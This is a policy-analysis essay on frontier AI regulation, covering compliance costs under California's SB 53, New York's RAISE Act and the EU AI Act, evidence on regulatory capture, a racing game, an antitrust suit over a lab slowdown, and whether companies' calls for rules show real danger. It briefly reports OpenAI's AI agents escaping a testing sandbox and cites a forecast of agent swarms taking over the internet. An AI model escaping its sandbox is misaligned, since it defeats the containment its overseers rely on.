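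Even a large error would not change the comparison with training costs. At $500 an hour, a generous rate, 2,810 hours cost $1.4 million. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend less than 0.3% of it on the first year's compliance.

The computing threshold of 10^26 operations gives a rough minimum for what a covered developer has already spent. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training since 2023, can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so reaching the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the training run costs about $140 million, before salaries, data and failed attempts. The compliance cost is about 1% of that. Newer chips make the run cheaper, but its price would have to fall a long way before compliance became a large part of the total.

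Published training costs for actual models are old, but they show a steep rise. The appendix to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, and cites a prediction of about $1 billion for frontier models in 2024 and $10 billion for the next generation. The first-year cost of complying with SB 53 would be 0.14% of a $1 billion training run, so the cost of chips keeps far more companies out of this market than the law does.

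The effect of Europe's rules is harder to judge. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, or up to €400,000 for some types. Those estimates are for AI systems in general, such as a tool for screening job applicants, and are of little use for judging the cost to a company training a frontier model. But the EU's top tier begins at a tenth of the US computing threshold, so by the same arithmetic a training run costing about $14 million can put a company in it. A developer of that size might well notice the cost of specialist testing and security.

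Complying with the state laws costs little, partly because they require what the leading companies already did. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted the frameworks it requires, and they let a company meet the reporting duty with model documentation it already publishes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that across the states, modest bills that mirror industry practice became law while the strictest failed. A newcomer has to build what an established laboratory already has, which gives the laboratory a small advantage, worth about $1 million.

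None of this evidence shows what the rules Anthropic now wants would cost. Embedded evaluators, outside testing and protection against foreign spies would cost far more than a published framework, though there seems to be no public estimate of how much. A waiting period could cost even more, because an expensive model earns nothing from outside customers until it is released.

### What earlier regulation did to competition

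The best-studied recent example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts how companies use personal data. It applies to companies of all sizes, with only minor relief for small ones.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that launches of new apps fell by half. In the first version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. They found that, relative to the United States, the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the money in the average deal fell by 39.6%. The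 study covered only the first few months after GDPR took effect, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

Two studies of web tracking tested whether the largest firms gained, which a fall in the number of start-ups does not show by itself. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the regulation took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. Because they were more likely to drop small suppliers, concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from Google and Facebook gaining relative share. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Christian Peukert and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites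 for 18 months. Every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its market share in advertising and analytics.

Johnson and colleagues found that the GDPR's overall effect on concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely. The GDPR evidence therefore supports the capture argument for costly rules that cover every firm, but it is mixed on how long the largest firms' advantage lasts.

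The American AI laws exempt small firms, and the GDPR mostly did not. This difference makes the findings on apps less relevant to AI, but it matters less for the findings on tracking. Small tracking suppliers lost business because websites dropped them, probably in part because a well-known supplier seemed legally safer. A hospital choosing an AI model could likewise prefer one that has passed a federal test to one from a start-up that was exempt. The start-up would then avoid the cost of the test but still lose the customer. This may partly explain why start-ups say revenue exemptions do not free them from compliance burdens, as Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, without giving figures.

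#### Drugs and airlines

Drug regulation has both protected established firms and opened the market to new ones. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked, not only that it was safe. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, although other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. The law also protected old drugs from cheap copies, because a company selling a copy usually had to repeat the expensive trials. In 1984 Congress kept the safety standard but let generic manufacturers rely on the original trials if they showed that their version acted the same way in the body. Generics made up about 19% of American prescriptions that year and make up about 90% now.

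Controlling who may enter a market is different from controlling how safely companies operate, as the US airline industry shows. In 1978 Congress began to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, which had kept new major carriers out, but left the FAA's safety rules in place. New airlines soon started flying despite the need for safety certification, though many failed and mergers later concentrated the industry again. For AI, this suggests that a test any developer can pass threatens competition less than a licence that an agency may refuse because the market has enough suppliers. None of the three AI laws contains such a licence.

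### Studies of influence on AI policy

Researchers who study the AI industry's lobbying have mostly found companies trying to weaken rules. This is also regulatory capture if it harms the public, but it is the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society in the United States and Europe. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They asked which policy outcomes would amount to capture and how companies were trying to achieve them. The channels that the experts named most often were:

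- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss (15 of 17 interviews)
- advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13)
- influence on academic research (10)
- control of information about the companies' systems (9)
- the status that officials grant to technical experts and famous executives (7)
- influence on the media (7)

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three raised effects on competition, and two of those doubted that companies want rules as a barrier. One said that barriers to entry don't apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other thought that AI companies weren't yet seeking protection because they hadn't yet commercialised their products successfully. That reason no longer applies, since Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in June 2026, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads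 like a Cold War playbook* notes. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want to turn its existing practice into law so that competitors have to match it. This version of the capture argument best fits the state laws.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews also took place before Anthropic asked for a power to block models, so they cannot show what that request would do.

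A larger study has similar findings but a less reliable method. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted industry tactics into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justifications in the articles, both arguments for fewer rules, were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). But the researchers collected the first 25 articles themselves because they dealt with capture, and chose the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three periods of AI policymaking. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. The two people reading each article agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it can't show how common they are, and the researchers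 say they did not set out to measure the extent of capture.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one way companies might capture regulation, by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The study extracted every source cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and more legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture the process. It did not measure how officials used the evidence they received. Private meetings, which Wei's experts considered important, leave no comparable record.

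Two other works disagree about how likely regulatory capture is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns against a central regulator, but concedes that technology companies in recent decades have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for protection against competitors and have more often exploited existing rules. If that pattern holds for AI, companies may be more likely to exploit a law after Congress passes it than to request one as protection against competitors.

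### Where exempting small firms may not work

#### Open models

California requires the same short report from developers that release open models for download as from those that sell access, so its law gives closed models no obvious advantage. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they are in the top tier.

In serious cases, the EU can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Wilson Sonsini. Developers of open models fear this power because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. The burden depends more on how a company distributes its models than on its size. It could hurt a small research group, but Meta might lose more.

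#### Models that businesses adapt

Sacks's worry about custom models doesn't match any of the three laws. In New York, companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's law should also leave out a company that fine-tunes a huge open model, because it requires that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Its definition is harder to read, though, because it adds the computing power of later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so the company might seem to be responsible for the total.

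The EU's guidelines treat a company that adapts a model as the model's developer only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that much computing would cost about $14 million by the estimate above. Few businesses adapting a chatbot to their own documents spend close to that. A company that did exceed the threshold would have to document only its changes.

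The original RAISE Act covered smaller models made by distillation from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the threshold for these models as $5 million in computing costs. The amended definition has no such clause. New York's legislators were therefore willing to regulate some fairly cheap models, at least until the governor negotiated the amendments.

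Exempting every business that adapts an AI model also has a drawback. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model with one company that builds a general-purpose system and others that adapt it. A weak standard for the adapters alone can make the final product less safe, presumably because the builder leaves the safety work to them. Suitable standards for both give better results than regulating either one alone. These results support starting with the large laboratories but not regulating them alone.

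#### A company that grows past the line

Companies sometimes stay small to avoid a rule. After the Enron scandal, American companies with at least $75 million in publicly traded shares had to report on their financial controls and have an auditor check them, while smaller companies got repeated extensions. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies below that threshold invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which helped them stay below it.

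SB 53 and the RAISE Act are unlikely to have this effect, because no sensible company with nearly $500 million in revenue would give up growth to save $1.4 million. New York's oversight fee might matter a little more. If the regulator divides its costs in proportion to revenue, a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold will pay little, but dividing them equally among five or six developers would favour the largest. Costlier duties would make the danger described in the previous section real.

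A newcomer in Europe may have duties before it has any income, but it may also escape notice. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that European regulators have implicitly relied on having only a few leading companies to track. An unknown developer could benefit from that for a while, which would help competition but make AI less safe.

#### A threshold that catches more companies each year

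A fixed computing threshold covers more companies as chips improve. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the $140 million training run would cost $35 million after five years. The revenue threshold would still exempt a small American company from the heavier duties, but inflation and ordinary growth gradually push more companies over that threshold too.

Officials can change the thresholds that determine which developers are covered. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York gave its regulator direct power to write rules on how the law works, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The European Commission must adjust its computing threshold when technology requires it. A regulator can respond faster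 than a legislature, but this leaves small developers less sure that they will still be exempt next year.

### The danger from small models

Supporters usually defend these laws on the grounds that small firms are exempt. Safety advocates weaken that defence when they argue, with good reason, that small models can also be dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, and therefore proposes eventually replacing computing thresholds with thresholds based on what a model can do.

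Suppose that a model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the state threshold, could one day help an amateur make a biological weapon. A law meant to prevent that would have to cover the model regardless of the size of the company that built it. Exempting small companies would then leave a serious safety gap, and closing it would impose on them the costs that Sacks predicts. Supporters of regulation can truthfully say that today's laws spare small companies, but they cannot promise that this will last if they also believe that rules should depend on how dangerous a model is.

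Sacks's side has a similar problem. If small models become that dangerous, harm to competition will not be a sufficient reason to leave them unregulated, just as it would not be for a small explosives maker. It would then be better to ask how small developers could afford to comply. A government laboratory could test their models for free, or a short screening test could spare most of them the full assessment. Generic drugs are an encouraging precedent, because Congress gave their makers a cheaper way to show safety instead of exempting them.

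### Design features against capture, and whether they work

A revenue threshold protects small companies from direct costs, and it is the best-supported feature of the existing laws. How companies behave near the $75 million line is a reason to make the duty rise gradually. California also tells its reviewers to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Both conditions make it harder for a regulator to use the definition against a company it dislikes. A capability threshold has advantages, but it gives developers less advance notice, because they may not know what a model can do until they have paid to train it.

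The strongest evidence is on who chooses the inspector. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less.

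Anthropic's June framework proposed something close to this, with evaluators who have no financial ties to the developer and a system for rating and assigning them. Anthropic's October draft let evaluators certify themselves. None of the three laws assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a common fund. California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use third parties.

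The evidence on officials who later work for industry is more mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in court, perhaps because winning cases impressed future employers. They did find signs of leniency in some groups, including lawyers based in Washington. Unlike the patent examiners, who were making decisions about their future employers, the lawyers were mostly suing companies that would never employ them. A waiting period before AI evaluators may join a laboratory they have examined therefore has better support than a ban on all industry jobs. A ban would also make it harder for the agency to hire engineers,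 since few would take a government job that closed off the rest of their careers.

Wei and colleagues sensibly recommend building up technical expertise in government and civil society and funding it independently of the companies, but their interviews cannot show that this works. Even the Gujarat result applies only partly to AI. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney again to check whether the first had lied. A second evaluator can likewise rerun a test of whether a model finds software flaws, but cannot verify by measurement a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

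## Whether the companies' request shows that rules are needed

Sacks thinks the companies would profit from the rules they want, but Trump has suggested that the rules would ruin them. In September he asked why the industry's leaders were calling for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Trump's explanation was a conspiracy. People who fear AI can start from the same puzzle and explain it more simply:

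1. Companies normally resist limits on their business.
2. The frontier developers know their technology better than anyone else does.
3. They are asking for limits.
4. So the danger is probably real, and the government should make rules.

The first premise holds only for limits that would hurt the companies, since companies have often asked for rules that suited them, like the oil refiners Stigler described. The second is mostly right. Developers work with their models for months before the public sees them, and they know about failures that nobody outside has heard of. But they have no special knowledge of how hospitals, armies or criminals will use a model, or of which laws work. The third premise is true of only some developers.

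Some of their fear also predates their evidence. Amodei wrote in November that he was working on the risks of AI as early as 2016, long before he helped to found Anthropic. His general worry was a reason for starting the company, so an outsider can learn little from it about what he has since found there. His change of mind about slowing down is more informative. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He now thinks a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That forecast will look bad if nothing close to it is possible by September 2027.

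### Testimony against interest

American courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. The federal rules make an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true. The exception exists because people seldom invent things that could cost them money or send them to prison.

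The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had caught a man with cocaine in his car, and he confessed but said the drugs belonged to someone else. The Court told judges to review such a confession statement by statement and admit only the parts that really incriminate the speaker, because people mix damaging truths with claims that help them.

Amodei's September essay is similarly mixed. He wrote that Anthropic had had incidents like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, though less severe. Regulators, rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers could use that admission against Anthropic, so it deserves extra weight. His request for permission to hold talks with competitors deserves no extra weight, because Anthropic might gain from such talks. His call for limits on every company deserves some, but less than the admission. According to *Why a swift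 AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), the investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". If Baker is right, Amodei's support for the proposals is not surprising.

The companies' admissions are the most trustworthy part of what they say, but these are mostly about the danger, not the remedy they request. The admissions are therefore better evidence that the danger is real than that the government should make rules.

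### How a company can fear the race and stay in it

Vance objected in September that if the companies are frightened, they could stop building. People had already raised this objection against the employees' open letter in July. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) noted that the signatories, who included Amodei, were asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. The signatories had answered this in the letter, citing the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

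Game theory makes this answer precise. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented, and each is a company's expected profit minus its expected share of the harm from any accident.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3. In this prisoner's dilemma, A's chief executive could sincerely want both companies to slow down, and say so publicly, while continuing to race.

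Now suppose a law imposes a fine of 2 on any company that races. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and loses 1 by racing. Both companies therefore slow down, get 3 each, and avoid the fine. Each is better off with the law than without it, so each has a reason to ask for it.

To deter racing, the fine has to exceed 1, and the companies have to expect to be caught. If inspectors caught only half of the racing, a fine of 2 would cost a racing company 1 on average, which would only cancel its gain from racing. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not how fast it is training the next one, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators.

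The law would be less necessary if the payoffs were different. Suppose racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, because a company that raced might destroy itself in an accident. A would then willingly slow down as long as it trusted B to do the same, so a credible promise might be enough. A company that calls the danger catastrophic seems to be describing this second case, unless it thinks it can race more safely than its rivals.

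Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is to improve the industry by example, not to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He argues that competitors copy practices that attract recruits and customers, and that this effect is stronger when Anthropic is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that Anthropic could set much the same example from second place.

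The law in the example also leaves out Chinese developers, who would not pay an American fine. Amodei accepts that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will "pull ahead", as Berkowitz quotes him. According to Fudan University's summary of another report, a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind without making anyone safer, so a useful pause would have to cover the leading laboratories of several countries at once and be verified.

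The race account explains how a company can sincerely ask for rules while it keeps building. It is not evidence that any company is sincere, because an insincere one could give the same explanation. The table would also fit two companies that want to fix prices, since each wants both to keep prices high but is tempted to undercut the other. A price agreement harms customers, while a slowdown might protect them and everyone else, but antitrust law does not easily distinguish between the two.

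### The dispute over antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote in September that it would help if the government mediated between the laboratories "or at least" enabled them to talk, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But two days later he disagreed about the waiver, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin.

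The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) says the companies' worries about antitrust had by then made many people suspect ulterior motives.

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and damages of three times their loss. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies made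 their agreement entirely in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance.

The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accept this argument, companies may stop asking for permission because their requests could be used as evidence against them.

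The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fear is a pretence, so the lawsuit gives little support to anyone who thinks it is. They do not object to a company slowing down alone. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Supreme Court has protected that kind of lobbying since 1961, when it ruled for railways that had campaigned for laws against competing truckers.

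A binding rule would avoid most of the antitrust problem. A company that waits 60 days because a statute requires it to has made no agreement with its rivals. Antitrust law therefore gives a sincere company another reason to ask for a rule instead of seeking an agreement with its competitors.

But the legal obstacle may be smaller than Amodei thinks. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. Most thought existing law was adequate, perhaps with guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer,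 also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver implies, and he outlined several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have one, because they could use it to collude.

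Whether the companies need an antitrust waiver depends largely on what they want to do together. Sharing test methods and incident reports is probably lawful already. A joint limit on how fast models improve is riskier. As the reason, one of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court would not accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Altman may therefore be right that evaluators need no waiver, and Amodei may be right that a joint limit on the pace of improvement would need one.

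### Motives besides excluding rivals

#### Displacing state laws

Anthropic's October draft would have overridden the three state laws on frontier AI, which is direct evidence that the company wanted, or was at least willing, to displace them. But in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further. The current state laws also cost so little to follow that no company would ask for expensive federal testing just to be rid of them. A wish to prevent stricter state laws in future is a more plausible motive, and it fits OpenAI better, since OpenAI fought SB 1047 and has preferred one federal regime for longer.

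#### Limiting liability

Amodei doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety. He wants responsibility for harm "apportioned based on fault", so someone injured by an AI system would have to prove that the developer was careless. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, though not as conclusive proof. A detailed federal rule could therefore help a developer in front of a jury even if Congress didn't change negligence law.

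That benefit is modest and an unlikely reason to ask for the government to have the power to block training. OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield is much stronger evidence of this motive, but that request was separate from its call for national standards.

#### Avoiding a harsher crackdown

The heads of the four laboratories endorsed pacing on September 12, about seven weeks before the midterm elections. Legislators were begging Speaker Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI, and Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms".

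The later timing fits this motive as well, since Amodei's proposals became stricter after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. But it also fits a sincere fear, because the incidents alarmed both legislators and the companies in the same months. Altman and Amodei had already asked for mandatory rules in 2023, when no crackdown was likely. Companies can have this motive only if legislators already take the danger seriously, so anyone who cites it to dismiss the companies' warnings has to explain why legislators are worried too.

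#### Advertising before a share offering

Anthropic filed for its share offering in October, and its shares began trading on November 19. It raised $81 billion in the largest initial offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A warning that a product may be too powerful to control also implies that the product is very powerful, which might appeal to investors. Olson thinks that combining dire warnings with fundraising has confused people about what the company really believes.

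One-day changes in share prices aren't good evidence on this question, because many things can cause them. Global markets dipped on the Monday after the September essay, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, when Amodei announced a delay in training and asked for stricter laws. The November essay came too late to advertise the offering, though Amodei and his colleagues presumably still held shares.

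Companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose material risks to investors, which gives them a more straightforward reason than advertising to talk about danger. No law requires them to ask for the government to have the power to stop their training runs, and most investors would see that power as bad news. So advertising may explain some of the warnings, but it doesn't explain the request very well.

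### Conduct that would tell the motives apart

An act is evidence of sincerity if a sincere company is more likely to do it than an insincere one. Acts that require a company to give up money or time usually meet this test, but publishing essays mostly doesn't. In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to make that kind of sacrifice by slowing down without waiting for the government, and said he would take a refusal as proof of regulatory capture.

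Sacks would learn a lot about a company's sincerity if it accepted his dare to slow down, but very little if it refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere company would slow down alone only 20% of the time, because of the race, and an insincere one 5% of the time. Slowing down would then multiply the odds that the company is sincere by four (20% divided by 5%), while continuing would reduce them only slightly, by a factor of 0.84 (80% divided by 95%).

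#### Anthropic's delay and its evaluators

Anthropic came closest to accepting. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Lotz quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

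A six-week delay is substantial compared with a rival's lead but small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all work stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks.

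A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have little reason to give them a six-week advantage by delaying its own training. But Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and the public has only its word that it would otherwise have started training in November. Companies also postpone training when they don't have enough chips.

Embedded evaluators could check a claim like that, and Anthropic says it has begun working with some. Anthropic also let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff before they published their finding about the company's speed. That finding was awkward for Amodei, its chief executive, who was urging everyone to slow down. But Anthropic can end the arrangement. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A law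 requiring this access would remove the objection, and Amodei has asked for one.

#### OpenAI's postponed offering

Altman said in a September interview that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He spoke the day before Amodei's essay and Sacks's dare appeared, so he was not reacting to either. The decision delayed raising a very large sum of money. But OpenAI may have had commercial reasons too. Karpf thought Anthropic was outcompeting it, so it might have preferred to wait for better results. Staying private also meant it did not have to publish its accounts.

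One costly act rarely outweighs everything else an observer believes about a company. Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI met that standard and Anthropic did not, yet Karpf trusts Amodei's sincerity and not Altman's.

OpenAI has also paused training. In late September Fortune reported a second pause, after the company's AI agents again escaped a sandbox, a closed testing environment. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's delay, because a company that cared only about its reputation would also stop after an escape.

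Either company would reveal more by supporting a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, or by accepting an evaluator it had not chosen and could not dismiss.

### Warnings from people who left

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning Trump dismissed in September, gave up his equity to leave the company, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Anthropic was about to hold the largest share offering in history, so he may have given up a lot of money. He no longer benefits from the race account, but he too gave it, telling Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

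Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, and it is hard to see how his remark could have helped the company sell shares or shut out a competitor, so it comes closer to testimony against interest than anything in Amodei's essays.

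David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He argued that OpenAI's method of finding problems after release and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

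These witnesses gain less from regulation than their former employers might, although a resignation can bring attention and sometimes a new career. They are also not a random sample. People who already fear AI are more likely to take safety jobs, and employees who are satisfied with their company's caution rarely publish essays saying so. Coxon and Robinson may also have read the same research and talked to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

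Robinson's complaint also makes it harder to argue from danger to rules, because he blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish safety reports. Robinson had written a dozen such reports and still thought the company was careless, so anyone who believes him should doubt that disclosure is enough. He wants AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). A federal regulator licenses and inspects nuclear plants, so changing the culture might take a stronger rule than any now in force.

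Some people outside the companies ask for much more than the companies do. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which sells no AI models, think it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Their view is evidence against the idea that the companies invented or exaggerated the danger for their own benefit, but it is weaker evidence because Lifland's group shares many assumptions with the companies' safety staff.

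### How far the request should move a reader

Bayes' theorem shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let "danger" mean a risk serious enough to justify binding rules. Then:

**odds of danger after the request = odds before × (chance of the request if there is danger ÷ chance of the request if there is none)**

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company would ask for rules 80% of the time if the danger were real. If concern about the danger were its only motive, it might ask only 10% of the time when there was no danger, so a request would be 8 times as likely if the danger were real. If it might also ask to avoid a crackdown, limit its liability or hold back rivals, it might ask 50% of the time when there was no danger, and a request would be only 1.6 times as likely if the danger were real.

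| Belief in the danger before the request | After the request, with no other motive | After the request, with other motives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 15% |
| 40% | 84% | 52% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% |

The companies' record fits the last column better. Someone who starts at 10% should remain doubtful, and someone who starts at 40% should move to about 50%. The request is evidence, but it should not change many minds by itself. It would fail to count as evidence only if the companies were just as likely to ask for rules when there was no danger, and even Sacks has not shown that.

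A fair calculation also includes the companies that did not ask for rules. Suppose Meta would ask for strict rules 30% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Its failure to ask then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 0.875 (70% divided by 80%), which lowers the reader's estimate from 52% to 48%. The effect is small because companies usually resist limits, which is the first premise of the argument. But people who cite Anthropic's request and ignore Meta's silence are leaving out evidence against their conclusion.

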